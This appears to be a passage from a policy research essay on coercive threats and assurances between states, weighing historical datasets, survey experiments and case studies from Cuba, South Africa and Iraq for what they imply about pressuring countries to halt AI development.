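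Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 threats, or 41.4 percent. Partial compliance counts as failure here, even when the target gave up most of what the coercer wanted. Deterrent threats seem to succeed somewhat more often. Sechser cites Paul Huth's estimate that threats to protect an ally or friend succeed about 59 percent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic's estimate of 50 percent for such threats among great powers. This weakly favours warning a country off a dangerous AI project early over demanding that it stop later. The evidence is weak because a deterrent threat looks successful whenever the other side does not act, even if it never planned to, and Sechser calls his own comparison tentative.

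The average also comes from disputes that are quite different from one over AI. About 59 percent of the threats concerned territory. A demand to halt AI development would belong with the 99 threats over policy, a category that includes demands to accept weapons inspectors. Only 20 of the 242 pairings of a coercer with a target were between great powers, including the American threats to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and 1970. Minor powers were the targets in 85 percent of the pairings, so the 41 percent average is a poor guide to what would happen if Washington threatened Beijing.

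The 210 cases are also not independent of each other. Japan appears as a coercer 28 times, largely because of its repeated threats against China, the Soviet Union and Mongolia in the 1930s, and China appears as a target 24 times. A Chinese official facing the latest Japanese demand in 1936 knew about the earlier ones, which presumably affected the response. A simple count treats each demand as unrelated to the others.

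### Why older conflict data mislead

Before Sechser's dataset, scholars usually tested ideas about threats with two larger datasets. The Militarized Interstate Dispute data list cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force short of war against another. The International Crisis Behavior data list crises in which a government saw a threat to its basic values, had limited time to respond and thought fighting had become more likely.

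The two datasets were not built to study coercion, and many of their cases involve no demand. The dispute data include airspace violations and shots exchanged by border guards. The crisis data include American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, which came without an ultimatum. When Sechser looked for his own cases in both, only 124 of the 1,881 militarized disputes between 1918 and 2001 and 117 of the 435 crises seemed to correspond to one of his threats, even with generous matching. Both datasets can also miss the most successful threats, because a target that gives in immediately may never produce a crisis.

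*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) showed that the choice of dataset changes conclusions. Many scholars had argued that democracies make more effective threats because their leaders answer to voters and so face higher audience costs for bluffing. Downes and Sechser found few successful democratic threats in the older data, and few threats of any kind. They also objected that the older data's outcome scores don't measure whether a threat worked, because a state can come out ahead in a crisis by winning a battle after the other side has rejected its demand, as happened over Kuwait. When they repeated the test on the threats in Sechser's dataset, democracies did no better than other states.

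Threats by democracies show no advantage, though they should if leaders can commit themselves by speaking in public and voters in democracies are best placed to punish them for going back on their word. Voters may punish broken promises more than empty threats, and the test of threats cannot rule that out. Still, the result is indirect evidence against assuming that a democracy's public declaration of limited aims is credible simply because a democracy made it.

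### Strength, shows of force and the next demand

Sechser also compared success rates across different kinds of threat. He offers the comparisons as first impressions, because he did not adjust any of them for other differences between the cases.

| Kind of threat | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Coercer did not | 47 | 59.6% |
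| Coercer had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| Coercer had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Coercer mobilised troops or staged a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Coercer did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
| Coercer was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Coercer was not | 145 | 42.1% |

Weaker coercers succeeded more often than stronger ones, by 23 percentage points. The assurance dilemma could explain this gap, but so could a target's concern for its reputation or strong coercers' tendency to demand too much.

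The gap could also arise from which threats states choose to make. Suppose a strong state wants something from its neighbours in 100 disputes. In 60 of them the neighbour gives way after a hint, so no explicit threat enters the record. The strong state threatens the 40 most stubborn neighbours, and 14 comply, a rate of 35 percent. A weak state also has 100 disputes, but its hints all fail, and it makes threats only in the 20 where its chances look best. Twelve of its targets comply, a rate of 60 percent. These invented rates are close to Sechser's real ones, yet the strong state got its way in 74 disputes and the weak one in 12. Nobody can tell from the recorded threats alone how much of the gap comes from this selection.

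The nuclear comparison rests on only six successes. The Soviet Union succeeded against France during the Suez crisis of 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the United States against the Dominican Republic in 1961 and Haiti, Yugoslavia and Iraq in the 1990s. Sechser thinks only the Suez threat could plausibly have involved the possible use of nuclear weapons. He notes that Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found instead that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. The results may differ partly because Beardsley and Asal counted crises instead of threats. Either way, a coalition of nuclear powers could not assume that a non-nuclear country would shut down its AI programme merely because it was outmatched.

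Threats backed by visible military preparations succeeded four times as often as those without. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the assurance dilemma, since the preparations seem on average to have increased the punishment targets expected for defiance by more than the punishment they expected even if they complied. But coercers who meant their threats were also more likely to mobilise, while governments that were bluffing probably avoided the expense. Part of the difference may therefore reflect the coercer's seriousness, which the target could have detected in other ways.

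The Stimson Center found a similar pattern in more recent American cases. Moving forces of any kind into a region from outside made success significantly more likely. The type of force mattered when the Center separated weak targets from strong ones. Ships and aircraft helped against weak targets, while ground troops made success less likely. Ground troops helped against strong targets, but ships and aircraft did not.

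The Center suggests that weak opponents doubt America's willingness to lose soldiers, and that troops facing strong opponents serve as a tripwire. Another explanation for the result with weak opponents is that ground troops can occupy a capital and replace a government, which ships and aircraft cannot easily do. A small country may doubt that an arriving army will leave once the stated demand is met. The Center does not propose this explanation, and its results cannot distinguish it from the one about casualties. If it is right, a coercer that wants to look capable of punishment but not conquest should threaten a weak target from the air or sea.

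*Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) has the finding most relevant to assurance. Across more than 200 coercive threats, coercers with limited ability to mount future challenges succeeded more often. This supports the idea that a target's decision to comply depends partly on the loss it expects from later demands, which is L in the earlier models.

In that study, constraints on the coercer reassured targets, and a constraint is harder to fake than a declaration. A state that cannot easily make further demands does not need to promise that it won't. A strong state has to create a substitute constraint, for instance by withdrawing its forces as the target complies or by giving a third party a say over renewed punishment, and it may be unwilling to do either. Another possible explanation for the result is that constrained coercers ask for less.

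### How large the demand is and how clearly it is put

George ranked defensive demands by ambition. The least ambitious is that the opponent stop short of its goal, the next is that it undo what it has done, and the most ambitious is that it change its government. He thought the last stretched coercive diplomacy to its limits, because a threat to change a regime is hard to describe as defensive. The ranking fits common sense, but seven cases are too few to show how much the success rate falls from one level to the next.

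Sechser found 23 threats, 11 percent of his total, that included a demand to remove or replace leaders. Three of these concerned leaders other than heads of state, as when Germany insisted in 1938 on choosing Austrian cabinet ministers. He does not report how often the leadership demands succeeded, but two of the six nuclear successes involved such demands or something close to them. American threats removed the remains of the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961, and in 1994 Haiti's military ruler, Raoul Cédras, gave up power and went to live in Panama. Pauly's remark that targets do not commit suicide for fear of death therefore applies most strongly to rulers who expect to be killed or imprisoned, since a ruler who believes exile would be safe has something to gain by complying.

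Promising not to seek regime change is not always enough either. In the first phase of the 2001 war in Afghanistan, the United States offered to leave the Taliban in power if they met its demands. It also refrained from attacking their front lines and from giving direct military support to their Afghan enemies. Jakobsen calls the offer unconvincing, and the Taliban did not comply. They may have disbelieved the offer, or they might have refused even if they had believed it. A dataset would record the same failure in both cases.

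Many coercers also put several demands behind one threat, which can entangle the demands. In 73 of Sechser's 210 cases, more than a third, the threat covered more than one type of issue, such as territory and a change of policy. This probably undercounts threats with several demands, because several demands of the same type appear as one. Sechser does not say whether threats covering more than one type of issue did worse than single-issue ones.

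The evidence on clarity is more direct. The Stimson Center found that non-specific American demands were less likely to succeed. It suggests that the target may misunderstand the demand and defy it by accident, or may conclude that Washington is undecided and will give way under pressure. A third possibility is that the target cannot tell how much it must do to comply with a vague demand, so it has no reason to expect relief. The study shows that clarity is correlated with success, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

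Vague demands are often also large. *Assumption #2* (Borghard, 2021) lists recent aims of American pressure, including stopping Iran's "malign activity" in the Middle East and changing China's trading practices. Both cover so much conduct that they would be hard to achieve however precisely Washington worded them. A demand to release a captured ship is clear and easy to meet. Comparing the two kinds of demand would make clarity appear to increase compliance even if it had no effect. But some clear demands require the target to give up a great deal. Borghard's list also includes persuading North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme, which is relatively easy to define compared with good behaviour.

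Borghard found that American strategy documents use the word "coercion" only when describing adversaries. They describe American policies meant to change what another state is doing with phrases such as "re-establishing" or "restoring" deterrence. "Restore deterrence" is useless as an instruction to a target because no act by the target would obviously count as compliance, so only the coercer can decide when the pressure should stop.

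Sechser's dataset cannot show how much clarity matters, because he included only threats with explicit demands so that he would not count misunderstandings as failed threats. His results do show that a clear demand is often not enough, since the target did not fully comply in 123 of the 210 cases.

### Sanctions and written exits

Unlike military threats, sanctions often come with written terms for ending them, because governments impose them through laws or orders. These can contain an expiry date, a scheduled review or a list of acts that will bring relief. Sanctions would therefore be the natural place to study the effect of stating exit conditions.

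The Stimson Center studied the narrower question of how sanctions affect military coercion. Success was significantly less likely when the United States already had sanctions on the target before a military operation, and less likely still when it added sanctions after the operation had begun. The Center's explanation is that sanctions suggest a reluctance to fight. But the United States may have imposed sanctions mostly in the hardest disputes, in which case the sanctions did not cause the failures.

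Another possible explanation is that the sanctions and the military threats were tied to different demands. If the target expects the older sanctions to stay even after it meets the new demand, complying averts only the air strike. However, the Center's summary does not specify whether they concerned the same demands.

Under the compliance rule, whether a target complies depends partly on how the sanctions can end. Suppose a government values a programme at 40 and would lose 100 from continued sanctions. The sanctions have no end date, and the coercer's legislature may refuse to lift them even if the government complies. The government therefore puts the chance that they continue at 0.6 if it complies and 0.9 if it defies the demand. Complying reduces its expected loss by only 30, which is less than the programme's value, so it keeps the programme.

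Now suppose the law says that the sanctions expire after two years unless the legislature renews them. A compliant target gains because inaction now ends the sanctions, but a defiant target also gains because it can hope to outlast them. If the chance of punishment fell to 0.5 after defiance and 0.2 after compliance, the difference would still be 0.3 and the target would still refuse. If the law instead ended the sanctions when inspectors certified that the programme had stopped, the chance might fall to 0.2 after compliance but stay at 0.9 after defiance. Complying would then save the target 70, and it would give up the programme. These figures are invented, and real legislatures may routinely renew sanctions against defiant targets, in which case an expiry date would work better than it does here.

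Gradual relief has a similar trade-off. If the coercer lifts part of the sanctions after each step the target takes, the target can check whether the coercer keeps its word before going further, and it never has to risk the whole programme on a single promise. But the coercer loses leverage with each step, and the target can stop halfway once it has won enough relief. Scheduled reviews let the coercer reward compliance regularly, but they also give it regular chances to raise new complaints.

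Testing these ideas requires data on how sanctions end, which Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel collected in their International Sanctions Termination dataset. Any test must also account for why governments choose one design over another. A government that expects to settle a dispute soon has reason to include an expiry date, while one that wants to punish an enemy indefinitely will leave it out. Sanctions with expiry dates might therefore end sooner, and more often in agreement, even if the dates caused neither outcome.

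### Threats and beliefs that leave no record

Selection affects the evidence on assurance as well as on strength. A target that trusts the coercer to stop may give way before anyone issues an ultimatum. Disputes that reach explicit threats are therefore likely to involve more distrust than most, so assurances may look weaker in these data than they are. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A government that knows the target will not believe its assurances may decide that threatening is pointless and attack without warning, and Sechser excludes such attacks because no threat came first.

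For each threat, he records the parties, the year, the type of issue, and whether the coercer displayed or used force. He also records whether the target lost 100 or more lives, whether it complied, and whether the coercer eventually took what it wanted by force. He does not record the coercer's promises, such as whether it disclaimed wider aims or said when the pressure would end. The data also don't show how often coercers broke their word, because the variable for the use of force covers the whole episode. A bombing raid that persuaded the target to give in is recorded the same way as one that followed its surrender.

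A researcher could add information about assurances to existing datasets of threats and sanctions, though explicit assurances may be too rare in public sources to support much statistical work. Pauly reports that Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus found nearly twenty times as many threats as assurances in a collection of American presidential statements about the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1989.

Even a complete record of promises would not show whether the target believed them. A target might ignore a coercer's repeated assurances that its aims are limited, or trust a coercer that gave no assurances, because of its past conduct. Pauly counts at least twenty-one times that states threatened sanctions or force over the spread of nuclear weapons. He examines only four countries, using government archives, interviews and, for Iraq, tape recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, to find out what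 their leaders thought would happen if they gave in.

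## Survey experiments on threats and promises

Survey experiments can control what a coercer promises and measure whether people believe it. Researchers write a short account of a crisis, randomly vary one detail across respondents, and ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, they can attribute a large enough difference between the groups' answers to that detail. However, the crisis is hypothetical, and respondents are usually members of the public, not the officials who would have to decide.

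### Americans as the target of a Chinese threat

In March 2018 Cebul and colleagues tested their argument about power and assurance on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the American president in 2025. A fictional Chinese president demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, an uninhabited chain that Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. He threatens "more active measures" if Washington refuses. The American president's security experts explain that China would harass and possibly fight American patrols to push the US military out of nearby waters.

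Cebul and colleagues varied two main details. Some respondents read that Chinese forces were superior and would win a clash in the area, and others read the same about American forces. Respondents also read that China and Vietnam had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands. In one version China had kept to the deal, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate.

Each respondent then chose one of four responses, ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it even if more than 100 Americans died. Respondents also rated two likelihoods on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The first was that China would contest the American military presence if the United States refused, which is close to q_d in the compliance rule. The second was that China would do so "at a later date" even if the United States gave way, which is close to q_c but also covers the fear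 of fresh demands.

| What respondents were asked about | Effect of Chinese superiority | The same, with controls | Effect of a kept deal | The same, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the assurance | −0.181 | −0.213 | +0.340 | +0.351 |
| Belief in the threat | +0.397 | +0.451 | −0.005 | −0.068 |
| Resolve to resist | −0.184 | −0.198 | −0.287 | −0.246 |

Each figure is the difference in average score between the two groups, in points on the answer scale. The columns with controls adjust for age, party, income and similar traits. Chinese superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, and its effect on the threat was about twice as large. A kept deal made the assurance more believable and had no detectable effect on the threat. Both made respondents less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues calculate that a record of restraint made the average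 respondent about 13 percent less willing. The effect of power on the assurance is the least secure result. Without controls, it is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold once Cebul and colleagues correct for having run several tests.

These numbers allow a rough check of the rule that a target's compliance depends on the gap between q_d and q_c. Chinese superiority raised q_d by 0.397 points and q_c by 0.181, widening the gap by 0.216. A kept deal widened it by 0.335, almost entirely by lowering q_c. If respondents cared about the gap, superiority should have reduced their resistance by about 64 percent as much as a kept deal did, which matches the ratio in the last row of the table. With controls, the two ratios are 84 and 80 percent. The close match is only weak support for the rule, because the margins of error are wide and there are only two treatments to compare.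 Respondents also chose their response before answering the questions about likelihood, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice.

A good record had a real but small effect. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", average belief in the assurance was 1.72 when China had broken its deal with Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept it. So even after five years of good behaviour towards Vietnam, the average respondent thought it about as likely as not that China would move against American forces after getting the islands. Cebul and colleagues point out that this was a hard test, since respondents read about only one past episode.

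The net benefit of power may also depend on how credible the target already finds the threat. The median respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so superiority had plenty of room to make the threat more convincing. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already close to certain, more power might add little to its credibility while still making the assurance less believable. A small country facing a coalition of great powers over its AI programme would probably be in that position.

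They also propose a follow-up that bears on AI. Assurances should matter more when the issues the coercer might raise later resemble the present one, because giving in now shows the coercer how the target will respond next time. For example, a demand to stop one training run could easily lead to a demand to stop a smaller one or to give up the chips.

### Conduct and words

Every respondent read the same verbal assurance, in which the Chinese president looked forward to peaceful relations once the dispute was settled. No version left out this assurance or had the president name an act that would end the harassment. The experiment therefore tests the effect of past conduct and cannot show whether a declaration of limited aims helps.

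In the version where China had pressed for new terms, respondents also read that Vietnam doubted China would "ever be satisfied with a compromise accord", which comes close to telling them what to conclude. Because every version included a past deal, the 13 percent is the difference between a good record and a bad one. The design cannot show whether a good record helps or a bad one hurts, which a coercer with no history of AI bargains would want to know.

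Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, raises another objection, that the China that went back on its deal had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression and not to the broken promise. Takei surveyed 1,515 American adults in May 2024 and held the country's behavior constant. Everyone read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. Takei asked how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

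Learning about the broken commitment lowered belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale and reduced the share of respondents likely to believe them by 18 percentage points. For Japan, average belief fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the drop of 5 percentage points in the share likely to believe was not statistically significant. So respondents punished a rival more than an ally for the same breach, even though the commitment was vague and the United States was only an onlooker.

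This gives a coercer, which is usually its target's rival, something to lose by breaking its word. But the loss appeared mainly in beliefs about promises. When Takei asked about support for the policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the government or its people, only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and China did not suffer more than Japan. The argument for public assurances also depends on the prospect of such a loss making a promise more believable, which Takei leaves open.

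The experiment that comes closest to separating the effects of words and deeds did not test threats. Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure*, described a rising, non-democratic power to staff at American foreign policy think tanks and to members of the public. They separately varied whether the power's foreign aid and investment, and its statements, supported or challenged the existing international order. Supportive conduct generally reduced the sense of threat more than supportive statements did. When the conduct was in line with prevailing norms, however, reassuring statements could reduce it substantially further.

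If that carries over to coercion, a declaration of limited aims would add to the reassurance the target gets from visible restraint, but would do little to offset behaviour that contradicts it. This is a large extrapolation, because a rising power that builds roads abroad is asking observers to believe something general about its ambitions, whereas a coercer is asking the target to give something up and trust that one particular punishment will end.

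Conciliatory actions can also fail to convince. In an experiment on a representative American sample, *Quick on the Draw* found that people saw the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This casts doubt on the idea that a strong coercer can reassure a target by withdrawing forces as the target complies. Withdrawal may still be worthwhile because it makes a renewed attack harder, whatever the target believes, but the coercer should not expect it to reassure the target much.

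### What leaders pay at home for a broken promise

In *Backing Out or Backing In*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether voters punish a president for breaking a promise. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. In their scenario, one foreign country invades another. The president either threatens to send troops or says the United States will stay out, and then either sends them or does not.

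Among respondents whose president threatened force and used it, 53 percent approved, compared with 41 percent when the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. Both presidents ended up using force, so the 12-point difference is the effect of breaking the promise. Failing to carry out a threat lowered approval more, by 22 points. Approval was 51 percent for a president who promised to stay out and did so, and 29 percent for one who threatened force and then did nothing.

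Justifying the reversal removed most of this penalty. Some respondents read that the president had new information showing that intervention was in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Among them, approval of the president who broke the promise to stay out rose to 51 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 percent for the president who had threatened war all along. A president who dropped a threat and gave a similar explanation did 14 points better than one who had never made a threat.

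Levy and colleagues' result suggests that many voters would accept renewed punishment of a target that had complied if the leader cited, say, intelligence about a hidden site. It also offers some support for precise exit conditions. Levy and colleagues think respondents may have disapproved less of breaking the promise to stay out because it named no conditions, so they could read it as applying only "at this time". The threat named the act that would trigger it, which made a breach easier to spot. Levy and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying how precise the promise was.

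The 12-point penalty may not be stable either. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for abandoning a threat. But respondents were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent.

Even the penalty for empty threats is open to dispute. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on a political science blog, argues that the usual comparison, between a leader who backs down and one who stays out, makes audience costs easier to find. It also reports that Americans disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down as well as their own, which is odd if the disapproval comes from concern for their own country's reputation. Levy and colleagues, by contrast, found that worries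 about the credibility of future American promises did much to explain the punishment. The criticism of the usual comparison applies more to the 22-point penalty for dropping a threat than to the 12-point penalty, which Levy and colleagues measured by comparing two presidents who both went to war.

None of these experiments directly measures the penalty that matters for coercion, which is the one a leader would face for breaking an assurance and punishing a country that had just done what he asked. In these scenarios, the president breaks a promise not to get involved in order to help a country that another country has invaded.

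### Harm that stiffens resistance

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) examines provocation, meaning cases where harm seems to have made a target more determined to resist. Its examples include Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Historical cases alone cannot show whether an attack raised a country's resolve or only revealed how resolved it already was, so the researchers also ran survey experiments on Americans about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea.

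Reading about an attack on the US military increased the share of respondents willing to use force from 40 to 64 percent. Respondents who read about the attack also tolerated higher economic losses, more military casualties and a greater risk of war. However, they could reasonably have concluded from the attack that China was more hostile than it had seemed.

To rule this out, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a version in which planes flew dangerously close and either narrowly missed each other or collided, killing the American pilot. Whether they collided was close to chance, so it revealed nothing new about China, and respondents' beliefs about Chinese intentions and capabilities were similar in both groups. Those who read about the collision still preferred more escalation. In another version, the pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol, and this had no effect on any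 of the four measures of resolve. People seem to have reacted to a death at the hands of an opponent, rather than simply wanting to make up for a loss. Reading about such a death made them care more about honouring the pilot and punishing China.

The collision result is a problem for coercive assurance, which works by changing what the target expects the coercer to do. If resistance rises while those expectations stay the same, better promises may not lower it again. In terms of the rule, the harm has increased what the target would lose by yielding, because yielding now also means leaving a death unanswered.

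This matters most for compellence, which often begins with some punishment. From their review of history, Dafoe and colleagues conclude that casualties, and especially deaths, are central to provocation. A government that sabotaged a rival's data centre might therefore provoke less than one whose missiles killed the staff, although the experiments did not test harm to property alone. They also suggest that the danger of provocation could explain why coercers often make their demands in private first.

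Even after a provocation, respondents said avoiding a conflict that could cost lives was their most important consideration, though both the attack and the collision reduced the weight they gave it.

### Respondents in China and Taiwan

Nearly all of these respondents were American, while much of the discussion about stopping AI by threat concerns pressure on China. Some experiments on related questions have used Chinese respondents. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* reports two online experiments, from June 2022 and June 2023. Russia's invasion was associated with a modest rise in Chinese support for using military force, in general and against Taiwan, and information about Western military aid to Ukraine curbed that rise. As deterrence theory would predict, evidence that others would resist seems to have made force less attractive to the Chinese public. China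 was the potential attacker in these experiments, so they bear on how its public would see a war of choice but offer little evidence about how it would respond to an ultimatum.

China Pulse's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) gives some idea of the domestic audience for a Chinese promise of restraint. In this descriptive survey of 2,506 respondents, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, 38 percent agreed that unification should not be by force under any circumstances, while 47 percent disagreed. Opposition to force had fallen since the summer. A Chinese leader who promised not to attack Taiwan and then attacked would be breaking his word before a public in which a large minority opposes force, though how far he would have to answer to that minority is a separate question.

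Taiwan is the closest real case of a population living under a standing compellent demand. In an April 2022 conjoint experiment, researchers showed people there hypothetical agreements with China whose terms were assigned at random. *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible* reports that Chinese concessions on sovereignty or security raised support for an agreement, Taiwanese concessions on the same subjects lowered it, and Chinese threats made no significant difference. *Taiwanese Public Opinion on the Chinese and US Military Presence* describes a survey experiment from late 2020 that also found respondents relatively insensitive to China's military presence in the Taiwan Strait.

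Respondents in the April 2022 experiment thought that accepting an agreement would make conflict much less likely, but more threats did not persuade them to accept one. They may have valued what they would have to give up more than the added safety. Or, after decades of living with Chinese threats, they may have learned little from one more line about them in a survey. The contents of the deal did change opinion, which suggests that a coercer would do better to ask for less or offer something in return than to make more threats.

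### From citizens to leaders

How far these findings apply to governments depends on whom the respondents represent. Ordinary citizens are the right people to ask in Levy and colleagues' experiment, because they are the voters whose approval a president might lose. In the Diaoyu experiment, respondents stand in for the officials of a threatened state, so applying the results to governments requires a reason to think officials would respond similarly.

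Cebul and colleagues give a reason to expect officials to respond much as ordinary people do. Earlier research found that members of the policy elite are more patient than the average citizen, look further ahead and are better at putting themselves in an opponent's place. A target has to look ahead to worry about whether the coercer will keep its promise, so if ordinary people worry about it, officials should too. The size of the effect might differ among officials, but Cebul and colleagues see no reason why its direction would.

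As a check, they repeated the analysis on the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had at least a college degree. With controls, a kept deal had a larger effect in this group than in the full sample. It raised belief in the assurance by 0.441 points, compared with 0.351 in the full sample, and reduced resolve by 0.375 points, compared with 0.246. Chinese superiority no longer reduced resolve by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because these respondents thought harder about what a strong China would do next, or perhaps only because there were few of them. This group only loosely approximates a national security council. Powers and Strange's sample of think-tank staff is a better approximation, and its answers closely resembled the public's, although think-tank staff seldom make foreign policy decisions themselves.

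Experiments also leave out much of what makes a leader's decision hard. Cebul and colleagues asked people to act as advisers, partly to keep party loyalty and moral disapproval from affecting their answers. This tests beliefs about threats and assurances more cleanly, but it removes the humiliation of giving way in public, which a real president would have to weigh. Real leaders can also read intelligence on the coercer's plans and ask for private guarantees before they answer.

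Surveys are probably least informative about the fear that the coercer really wants to overthrow the target's rulers. A ruler who suspects that a demand is the first step towards his own removal may lose his office, his freedom or his life if he guesses wrong. Survey respondents face no such risk. In a scenario where Americans choose whether to surrender uninhabited islands, the imaginary president doesn't face it either.

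## Case studies of declared aims and exit conditions, 1962 to 2015

There is some evidence of how rulers who feared for their survival judged threats and promises, and much of it comes from Pauly's studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

He uses process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see what the people making it knew and feared at each point. He looks for moments when a government considered how to answer the pressure, then rates as low, medium or high how strongly its leaders expected punishment if they refused and relief if they gave way. He compares each country mainly with itself a few years earlier, which holds constant much that differs between countries such as Iran and South Africa. If leaders conceded when only the threat had become more believable, that would count against his argument that coercion needs assurance.

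The sources vary in quality. Saddam Hussein taped his meetings, so the evidence on Iraq includes what he told his own advisers. For Iran, Pauly relies largely on American and Israeli officials describing what they thought Iranians believed. Nobody knows what happened to Libya's government records after the 2011 civil war. Pauly discusses Cuba briefly and does not cover Kosovo.

### Cuba: a public pledge and a secret trade

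In October 1962 the United States found that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that Moscow remove the missiles. He backed the demand with the threat of an invasion of the island, which could have led to nuclear war.

On 27 October Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba once the missiles had been removed under United Nations supervision. The letter, which the White House published, combined an exit condition with a declaration of limited aims. Kennedy's brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador in private that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept this secret. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey about six months later,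 and for twenty-five years American officials refused to acknowledge the trade.

Those officials described the crisis as a contest of nerve that Khrushchev lost. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the closing chapter of his book, Pauly sides with a minority of scholars, among them Robert Jervis, who think the pledge not to invade Cuba was enough without the missile trade. He relies on Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who found in Russian archives that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept Kennedy's letter, which did not offer to remove the Jupiter missiles.

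The archival evidence weakens the claim that the trade was necessary, but it does not show how much of Khrushchev's retreat was due to the pledge and how much to the threat. He may have been ready to accept any tolerable way to avoid nuclear war. The pledge did give him something to show for retreating, since he could say he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and had now obtained that protection.

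The United States never invaded Cuba, even though Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors and Washington could have argued that the condition had not been met. But American leaders read the pledge narrowly, and covert efforts to overthrow Castro continued for several years.

### South Africa: one punishment for two demands

From 1975 the United States and other governments pressed South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. Many of these governments were also punishing South Africa for apartheid, its system of racial segregation under white minority rule.

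In the summer of 1977 Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and Moscow alerted Washington. President Jimmy Carter wanted above all to prevent a test, and wrote on a memo that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face. South Africa promised not to test and denied that it had meant to. But its officials expected sanctions to grow whatever they did about the bomb. Andre Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, recalled thinking, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa later built six bombs.

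President Ronald Reagan tried to keep apartheid separate from the nuclear dispute, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto and combined sanctions over apartheid with a ban on nuclear trade in one law. An American envoy told the foreign minister, Pik Botha, that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not end the broader sanctions unless South Africa also made political reforms. Pauly attributes South Africa's refusal to join to the linking of these demands.

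His own evidence also supports the simpler explanation that the South African government may have valued its weapons more than any relief on offer. When Reagan played down the demand for political reform at a meeting in May 1981, Botha still did not want to sign, because doubt about whether South Africa had the bomb was itself a useful deterrent. Cuban troops were in Angola with Soviet support. The meeting is a weak test, though, because Reagan was also relaxing the nuclear demand.

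The 1986 US law imposing sanctions on South Africa contained an exit condition, a list of five steps that included freeing political prisoners and legalising opposition parties. In September 1990 President George H. W. Bush told South African President F. W. de Klerk that South Africa had to complete all five. It did so by June 1991. On 10 July South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Bush lifted the law's sanctions the same day.

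The United States kept its word, but the list probably did not cause South Africa to disarm. De Klerk had decided in 1989 to dismantle the bombs and end apartheid, and Pauly thinks he disarmed mainly to avoid leaving nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government.

### Iraq: sanctions that would outlast compliance

After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and sent in inspectors. Paragraph 22 provided for relief from sanctions once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The sanctions had no expiry date, so the United States could keep them in place by withholding its agreement.

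Saddam ordered his officials to destroy the forbidden weapons. They did so in secret and destroyed records that could have proved it, because the leadership feared that a full confession would give Washington a reason to attack. Iraq then admitted only what it believed inspectors already knew. By August 1991 Saddam was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

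For several years Saddam kept trying to get the sanctions lifted. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its factories and laboratories, which it had resisted for two years, hoping the Security Council would lift the sanctions in return, but the Council kept them in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, planning to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief, and backed down when the United States held the coalition together.

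France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by easing the sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Under that condition, Iraq gained nothing by moving from half compliance to nearly full compliance. It also had to prove that it had no weapons left, although it had destroyed much of the evidence. In 1998 Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had met 95 percent of the requirements in three years and might spend another ten years on the remaining 5 percent.

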